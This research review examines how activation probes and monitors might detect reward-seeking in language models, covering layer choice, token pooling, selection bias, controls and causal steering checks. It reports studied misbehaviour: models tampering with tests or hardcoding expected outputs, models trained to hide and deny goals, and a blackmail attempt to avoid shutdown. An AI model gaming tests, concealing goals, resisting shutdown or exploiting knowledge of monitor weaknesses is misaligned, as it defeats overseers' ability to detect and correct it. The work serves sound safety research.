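The monitor works on unseen adapters, but it could get a high F1 on one adapter without distinguishing that adapter's hacks from its honest answers. If nine in ten of an adapter's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95. The average reading also rose with the share of hacking examples in training, which would happen if the monitor were partly detecting which data a model was trained on. That could be useful for screening adapters, but a difference in writing style between the two training sets could produce some of the same signal.

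Wilhelm and colleagues also fitted classifiers to each layer separately. Keeping more components of the sparse features, up to 256, improved accuracy at most layers in all three models. These accuracies again measure how well a layer separates the two adapters, so the most accurate layer may not be the best one for catching an individual hack.

The signal's position in the text varied between models. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's signal started high and fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end of the reasoning. These patterns held for reasoning of different lengths. A monitor that read only one position could therefore work well on one model and poorly on another, even at the same layer.

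### A probe that learned from individual actions

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled attempts by what the model did rather than by which version of it was running. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems in up to three turns. In one environment the model could edit both the tests and its solution, and in the other only its solution. Another language model examined the final files for shortcuts, such as altered tests or solutions that recognise the test cases and print the expected answers. A human check of 305 attempts matched the labels 97 per cent of the time.

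The labels count a shortcut even if it fails, and this choice had a large effect. On problems with editable tests, a probe trained to detect only successful exploits had an AUROC of 0.30 for attempted shortcuts, meaning it usually scored them below honest attempts. This is probably because its training data counted failed shortcuts as negative examples. The same type of probe reached 0.96 when trained to detect all attempted shortcuts. The result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B, but the difference was much smaller in Qwen when the tests were read-only.

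Jiang and colleagues built two kinds of activation probe. One averages or samples tokens at 22 of the model's 36 layers, from layer 1 to layer 35. The other uses only layers 18 and 24, scores every token, and averages the eight highest scores. They compared both with a simple classifier that uses only the finished files. The AUROCs below are for problems that the probes weren't trained on. They compare attempts at the same problem, so identifying which problems are easy to cheat on doesn't improve a detector's result.

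| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, 22 layers | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Activations, layers 18 and 24 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations and file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Reading more layers didn't compensate for a simpler way of combining tokens. The choice of layers also made little difference to another type of probe, which reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. Extending that probe's search from 12 layers to all 36 changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. In this task, information about the shortcut seems to be available in enough layers that no single one is essential.

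Once the files were complete, the file classifier did almost as well as the activation probes, because the target was visible in the files by design. The probes can be used earlier, however. A tenth of the way through the final turn, the two-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.89 with editable tests but only 0.62 with read-only ones. Halfway through, the figures were 0.94 and 0.87. With read-only tests, most of the signal therefore appeared as the model wrote the shortcut. The higher early figure for editable tests may partly reflect tampering in previous turns, which the model could still see.

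We can learn little about reward-seeking from these acts, because the model was told in its prompt that its only goal was to pass the tests "by any means necessary". With read-only tests, it was also told that printing the expected outputs would count as success, so a model that took this shortcut could have been following instructions. When Jiang and colleagues removed that permission, shortcuts in that environment fell from 22 to 0.9 per cent of attempts. With editable tests, the rate was still about a fifth after they removed "by any means necessary".

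The probes transferred fairly well to these neutral prompts. At a threshold that gave 1 per cent false alarms on the original test set, the two-layer probe caught 73 per cent of the shortcuts with read-only tests, though there were only 37, and flagged 0.1 per cent of honest attempts. With editable tests, it caught 82 per cent of shortcuts and flagged 3.0 per cent of honest attempts.

The researchers also subtracted the probe's score from the reward while training Qwen3-8B. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent. This drop could mean that training made the model less inclined to pursue reward, or that it taught a still reward-seeking model that shortcuts no longer increase its reward.

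### Awareness of a grader

Anthropic's monitors for Claude have a different target, grader awareness. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report released with the model, describes a monitor of internal activations that found signs of it in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor could find these signs even when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

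That figure measures how often the monitor fired, not how accurate it was. Suppose the model is aware of a grader in 2 per cent of episodes, and the monitor catches all of these but also fires in 3 per cent of the rest. It would fire in about 5 per cent of episodes, and most of its alarms would be false. Even a perfect monitor of awareness would fire in some episodes where the model recognised that its work would be graded but behaved as it would have anyway.

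Reading activations could still catch reward-seeking that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So they must have taken some of those actions without writing any reasoning about the grader.

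The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that linear probes showed the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so some rewarded behaviour seems to depend on that representation. But the experiment, as Højmark and colleagues describe it, didn't test cases where the grader rewards something users or developers don't want, so it doesn't show what the model would do in such a conflict. In their shorter account, they classify both of Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

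### Has anyone tested a probe against the disposition?

Nobody appears to have validated a probe against a measured disposition to seek reward. Developers trained the monitors to detect an adapter, a shortcut or awareness of a grader, and tested them against labels of the same kinds. The grader gap is measured from behaviour alone, and no one has yet checked whether any probe's readings predict it.

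A probe can do well on the existing targets without detecting reward-seeking. In the simple model, a·g + b·d, a probe for information about reward measures g, what the network believes its grader wants. Reward-seeking depends on a, the effect of that belief on behaviour. Two networks can have the same g while a is 0 in one and 3 in the other. Steering comes closer to measuring a, because it changes the representation of g and tests how much behaviour changes in response, but only if the steering vector alters little besides that belief.

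The models that Højmark and colleagues trained would allow a stricter test. The two copies of a model that read opposite documents have different beliefs about the grader but started with the same disposition. A probe for reward-seeking should therefore give similar readings for both, while a probe that detects the grader's preference should not. Conversely, if the versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the grader or users read the same documents, their beliefs should be similar, and a probe for the disposition should score the version trained to please the grader higher. The four o3 checkpoints alone would be a weak test, because anything that increases steadily during training would correlate with the grader gap.

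## Where should a probe for a learned goal be placed?

For a language model, a reasonable default is to read the residual stream at several layers between about a third and nine-tenths of the way through the network, on tokens shortly before and during the choice that the goal should affect. Nobody has yet validated a probe for a learned goal, so this default is based on the many related properties that researchers have read well in this range. The test cases probably matter more than the exact layer, because a probe at any depth can be accurate and still detect something other than the goal.

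A search for such a probe could go as follows:

1. Decide what the probe should detect, such as what a grader rewards or a disposition to pursue it, and collect cases in which this differs from the intended goal.
2. Choose which tokens to read and how to combine them.
3. Fit probes at several depths, and in the head if it still exists.
4. Choose among the probes on one set of cases and measure the winner on another.
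5. Run controls that could explain the result without a learned goal.
6. Change the activations and test whether the model's choices change.

### What a result at each site would mean

| Site | If a probe works | If a probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | The model represents the property, perhaps only as general knowledge | The property may be in another form or on other tokens, or later layers may compute it |
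| Late layers | The property is available near the output, perhaps because the model is about to write it | Earlier layers may already have used the property |
| Encoder output | The head could use the property | The head may use a form that the probe can't read, or get the property from earlier layers |
| Inside the head or predictor | The property is readable in the part closest to the loss | The head may have filtered out something that the encoder keeps |
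| Value head | The critic's predictions follow the property | The policy may still pursue it |

If a head has several layers, all of them are worth probing, since the associations that DINO learned from its training pairs were clearest in the middle of its head. A language model's output layer has no inner layers to probe, so the practical choice is among the encoder's layers. A failed probe at any of these sites is weak evidence that the goal is absent, and a successful one doesn't show that the model pursues the goal.

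A value head needs no probe, because its output is already a prediction of reward. If the prediction rises when a coding agent opens the test files, the value head has learned that editing tests tends to lead to higher reward. The policy may have learned this too, or the value head may have learned it from early attempts that the policy no longer makes.

### Late, middle or several layers?

When researchers changed only the loss used to train image networks on a task, the networks differed mainly in their late layers, which are closest to the objective. If training on reward works the same way, its effects should also be clearest in the late layers. However, reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights at nearly every depth, and the last layers also compute the next-token prediction.

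*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) identifies a band of layers before this preparation takes over. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, immediately or later, and averaged the results over many texts. This gives one direction per token, and the tokens that score highest for an activation form a short list of words describing it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists were mostly noise in the first third of the network. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through, they contained words for abstract concepts that persisted from token to token. In the last layers, they showed the next token instead.

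The band may partly reflect the method, which could be missing concepts in early layers. In a check that didn't depend on the method, the researchers fed in a blend of two country names. Activations in early layers varied smoothly with the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, activations switched sharply between one country and the other.

The researchers also examined a model trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide this aim. At the start of its answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 in this band. They never did in a baseline model without the hidden objective. This result is encouraging for a probe in the band, but the researchers knew which words to look for. A goal that reinforcement learning produces without any description in words may have no matching token, and the researchers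 warn that well-practised behaviour might not pass through these representations.

Probes on late layers can also generalize poorly to new data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes linear probes that graded language learners' writing from the activations of Qwen3-4B. After about layer 25 of 36, the probes seemed to capture nothing that worked on other collections of texts.

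Middle layers keep more information than late layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that probes on a multilingual set of text tasks worked best around 70 per cent of the way through Qwen3 models and about halfway through Llama 3 and Gemma 3. But the extra information, such as general knowledge about graders and cheating, gives a probe more ways to succeed without detecting a goal.

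A probe that reads several layers avoids the need to find the right one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) predicted whether six models needed a tool to answer a question. Joining all the layers gave an AUROC 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better of the middle and last layers. The middle layer beat the last one in four of the six models. Part of the gain may come from the probe's larger size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe receives about 135,000 numbers from the joined layers instead of 4,096 from one layer, which also makes it easier to overfit the training data.

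A less flexible alternative is to fit one probe per layer and average their scores. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared this with probes that read layers and tokens jointly, using six layers spread from 30 to 90 per cent of the depth. The task was to detect steps in which an agent pursued a hidden side task. On most of the larger models, all the designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another, but on Kimi K3 the joint probes reached 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. Averaging is a sensible first choice when there are few labelled cases. Joint probes may be worth the extra weights when there are many, as in this study, which had about 153,000 training examples. Neither method identifies the layer that influences behaviour.

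### Which tokens to read

At every layer, a transformer has a separate activation for each token, which can depend only on that token and the ones before it. A probe at the end of the prompt can therefore detect only what the model has computed before it starts to answer. If the probe works there, it gives an early warning, and its result can't come from the text of the answer. A probe on the answer's tokens usually has more information to use, but it may detect the model's behavior instead of the reason for it.

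A signal can also fade and return as a model reasons. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option, then tested how well a probe could recover the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. Accuracy was high at the beginning, near chance in the middle and higher again towards the end, so a probe applied only in the middle would have missed the signal.

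In Anthropic's July 2026 study, the position mattered even within the first few tokens. The researchers gave ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and read its activations at the start of its answers. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were most prominent when they made the answer begin with "I" and read the activations at that token. The signal was weaker when they averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own answer.

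Researchers can also create a suitable position by adding a question. Hollinsworth and colleagues appended questions such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This cancels anything in the context that affects both scores equally. But the probe detects statements that the model represents as false, so it can reveal a goal only if the model lies about something related to that goal.

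A probe's input should exclude tokens that give away the label. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the instructions called the assistant honest or deceptive. A probe that read the instructions could have detected just the word "deceptive", so they used only the unfinished factual sentence that followed, which was 7 of 56 tokens in their example. In another dataset, they excluded the formatting tokens that mark each speaker's turn. These made up 53 per cent of a training example and were the same in both classes, so including them diluted the signal.

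### Combining the tokens

If the signal could fall on any of many tokens, the probe has to combine them, which is called pooling. Suppose a probe scores each token of three 100-token answers. In one answer, the model cheats in five tokens, which score 4, while the rest score 0. The other two answers are honest. The last token scores 0 in the cheating answer and in the answer with a stray high score. The pooled scores would be:

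| Answer | Mean | Maximum | Mean of top eight | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats in five tokens | 0.2 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Honest, every token scores 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Honest, one stray token scores 4 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean score is higher for one honest answer than for the cheating one because averaging dilutes a brief signal. A single stray score can raise the maximum as much as cheating does, and stray scores are more likely in long answers. Averaging the eight highest scores works best here, but it would do worse if the signal were weak and spread over the whole answer.

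A probe can also learn which tokens to weight. In attention pooling, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) both describe, the score in its simplest form is

Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, the learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and the learned vector v scores the token. The extra vector makes the probe more flexible but easier to overfit.

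No pooling method is best everywhere. When *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text, the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum worked best for the other two. Token position also affects how well a probe transfers to new kinds of data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared probes at the point where a sentence becomes ungrammatical with probes at its end. Probes at the earlier point were on average 14 per cent more accurate on the type of error they had trained on than on other types, while for probes at the end the gap was only about 7 per cent. For a goal that should affect many kinds of task, the position that transfers best may be a better choice than the one that scores highest on the training task.

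### How a search can make a useless probe look good

Suppose researchers have 50 cases in which a model has some goal and 50 in which it doesn't, and a probe whose scores have nothing to do with that goal. On average its AUROC is 0.5, with a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058

where m and n are the numbers of cases of each kind. A single useless probe would rarely reach 0.67, which is almost three standard errors above chance. But if the researchers try 30 layers at 10 token positions, they have 300 chances. The best of 300 independent useless probes would score about 2.9 standard errors above chance on average, or 0.67.

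Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores tend to be high or low together, and the real figure is lower. If the 300 choices behaved like 20 independent ones, the best would score about 0.61. More data also lowers the figure. With 500 cases of each kind, the best of 300 independent choices would score only about 0.55.

The remedy is to choose the probe's layer and position on one set of cases and report its AUROC on another. A probe selected only by chance would then score 0.5 on average. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) searched twelve layers and found that the highest accuracy was only 0.001 to 0.019 above that of a layer chosen on separate data. The gap could be larger in a search for a rare goal, which is likely to have fewer cases and more choices.

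Besides the layer and position, researchers can choose the pooling method and the features. *PoolBench* (2026) catalogues many pooling methods, including ones that use only the first token, only content words or only names. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranks combinations of layer, pooling method and features, then adds further layers as long as performance improves. Each comparison increases the risk that an option looks good by chance, so the final test needs cases that were not used in any of them.

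The two sets must also contain different problems, not just different attempts at the same ones. Otherwise a probe can score well by detecting which problems usually lead to cheating. Mirtaheri and Belkin kept every version of a question on the same side of the split, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) grouped its data by question for cross-validation.

Fixing the layer in advance avoids this part of the search. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer about 44 per cent of the way through each of three models before they ran their experiments. In every model, the AUROC at that layer, averaged over three concepts including truthfulness and sentiment, was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths. This is a good layer to start with, but other layers are worth reading too, because a narrow goal learned late in training may be harder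 to find than truthfulness.

### Controls

A text-only encoder shows how much of a probe's result depends on the model's activations. Researchers give the same text to a separate model, or count its words, and fit a classifier to the output. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires its probe to beat a weighted word count by at least 10 percentage points. A stronger test uses cases that the text can't settle. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

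Another baseline is to ask the model whether it lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for eight models with implanted goals, comparing the probabilities that each model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. The probe added little in this test, but it may still be more useful if a model learns to hide signs of lying in its answers.

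A random projection multiplies the input features by a matrix of random numbers, and the same type of probe is then applied to the result. This shows how much of the target a probe can easily recover without learned features. In the robot experiments, that was a large part of what a probe could recover from the best policies.

Probing the model from before reinforcement learning shows what information it already had. Researchers should use the same layer, tokens and pooling method for both models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for example, compared training checkpoints at a fixed layer. Researchers should test the later model's probe, unchanged, on the earlier model, and also train a new probe on the earlier model. If only the new probe works, the information was already present but in a different form.

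Anthropic's model that cheated on coding tasks shows why this control matters. Before reinforcement learning, its developers had fine-tuned it on documents describing ways to cheat. Words such as "fake" were already prominent after this fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning made them more so. Someone who compared only the finished model with an ordinary one would have attributed the whole effect to reinforcement learning.

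Testing a probe across personas shows whether its reading depends on the persona the model has adopted. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. The probe identified false denials with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers but only 0.75 for free-tier customers. At a threshold that gave 2 per cent false alarms, it caught 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers and 2 per cent of those to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense "believe" that it has no such goal. A low reading can therefore mean that a goal is inactive in the current persona rather than absent from the model.

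The most important control is a set of tasks where the reward does not match the intended goal. In ordinary training, correct programs usually get a high reward. If correctness and high reward coincide in 95 of 100 cases, a probe that detects only correctness will predict reward with 95 per cent accuracy. Researchers therefore need to include correct programs that get a low reward and wrong programs that get a high reward. Bajwa and Poesio used the same idea for sycophancy. In 29 per cent of their non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agreed with a user who was right, so a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify them. If a probe measures a disposition to seek reward, its reading should also stay the same when only the model's belief about its grader changes.

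### Testing whether behaviour depends on the signal

A causal check should use the tasks where the goal and the reward conflict. If a model chooses an action because it expects a reward, changing its representation of what the grader rewards should change its choice on these tasks. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect.

Removing the probe's direction is a weak version of the check. Suppose a layer stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Removing that number disables the probe, but later layers can still use the second. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this happens in small networks, where a new probe fitted after the removal recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Duplicate storage may also explain why erasing the preference vector in Gemma left nearly all of the model's choices unchanged.

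Jiang's alternative is to fit a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until linear probes no longer beat chance or the procedure reaches a set limit. This still removes only information that a linear probe can read. On two simple tasks that required a network to track a changing state, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing all the directions found by the repeated procedure eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4 per cent.

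The best layer for reading can fail the check, for example because the model may have already made its choice and kept a readable copy, as in the preference experiments. In Pythia-410M, fine-tuned to track nested brackets, Jiang's probe worked best at layer 22, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 9. Bajwa and Poesio also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. The check should therefore cover earlier layers too.

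The probe's direction may be wrong for steering even at the right layer, as in the grid experiments. One cause is unequal noise. Suppose that two coordinates of an activation both rise by 1 when a concept is present. Within each class, the first coordinate varies a lot (variance 4) and the second only a little (variance 0.25). The best linear probe gives them weights of 1/4 and 4, so it mostly ignores the noisy coordinate. If the values are normally distributed, this probe has an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.75 for a probe with equal weights. But when the concept appears, the activation moves by (1, 1), and the later layers may respond to both coordinates.

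Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two kinds. They set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, then compared the effects. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference between the class averages than the best probes were, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A researcher should therefore try the difference between averages as well as the probe's own direction before concluding that a signal has no influence.

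A readable direction may also have few connections to the components that determine the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model. Anthropic's July study found a similar contrast after splitting each concept's vector into a small part made of word directions, which held about 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping one concept for another along the small part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally large swap along the remainder.

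One intervention in the same study did change behaviour. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the middle band of layers. The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and made 13 blackmail attempts in 180 runs, up from 0. Recognising the test had therefore restrained the model in some runs, although it still refused in most runs after the directions were removed.

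A probe that fails the causal check can still serve as an alarm if it works on new data. But if developers use its readings as a training signal, it may stop measuring what it did before.
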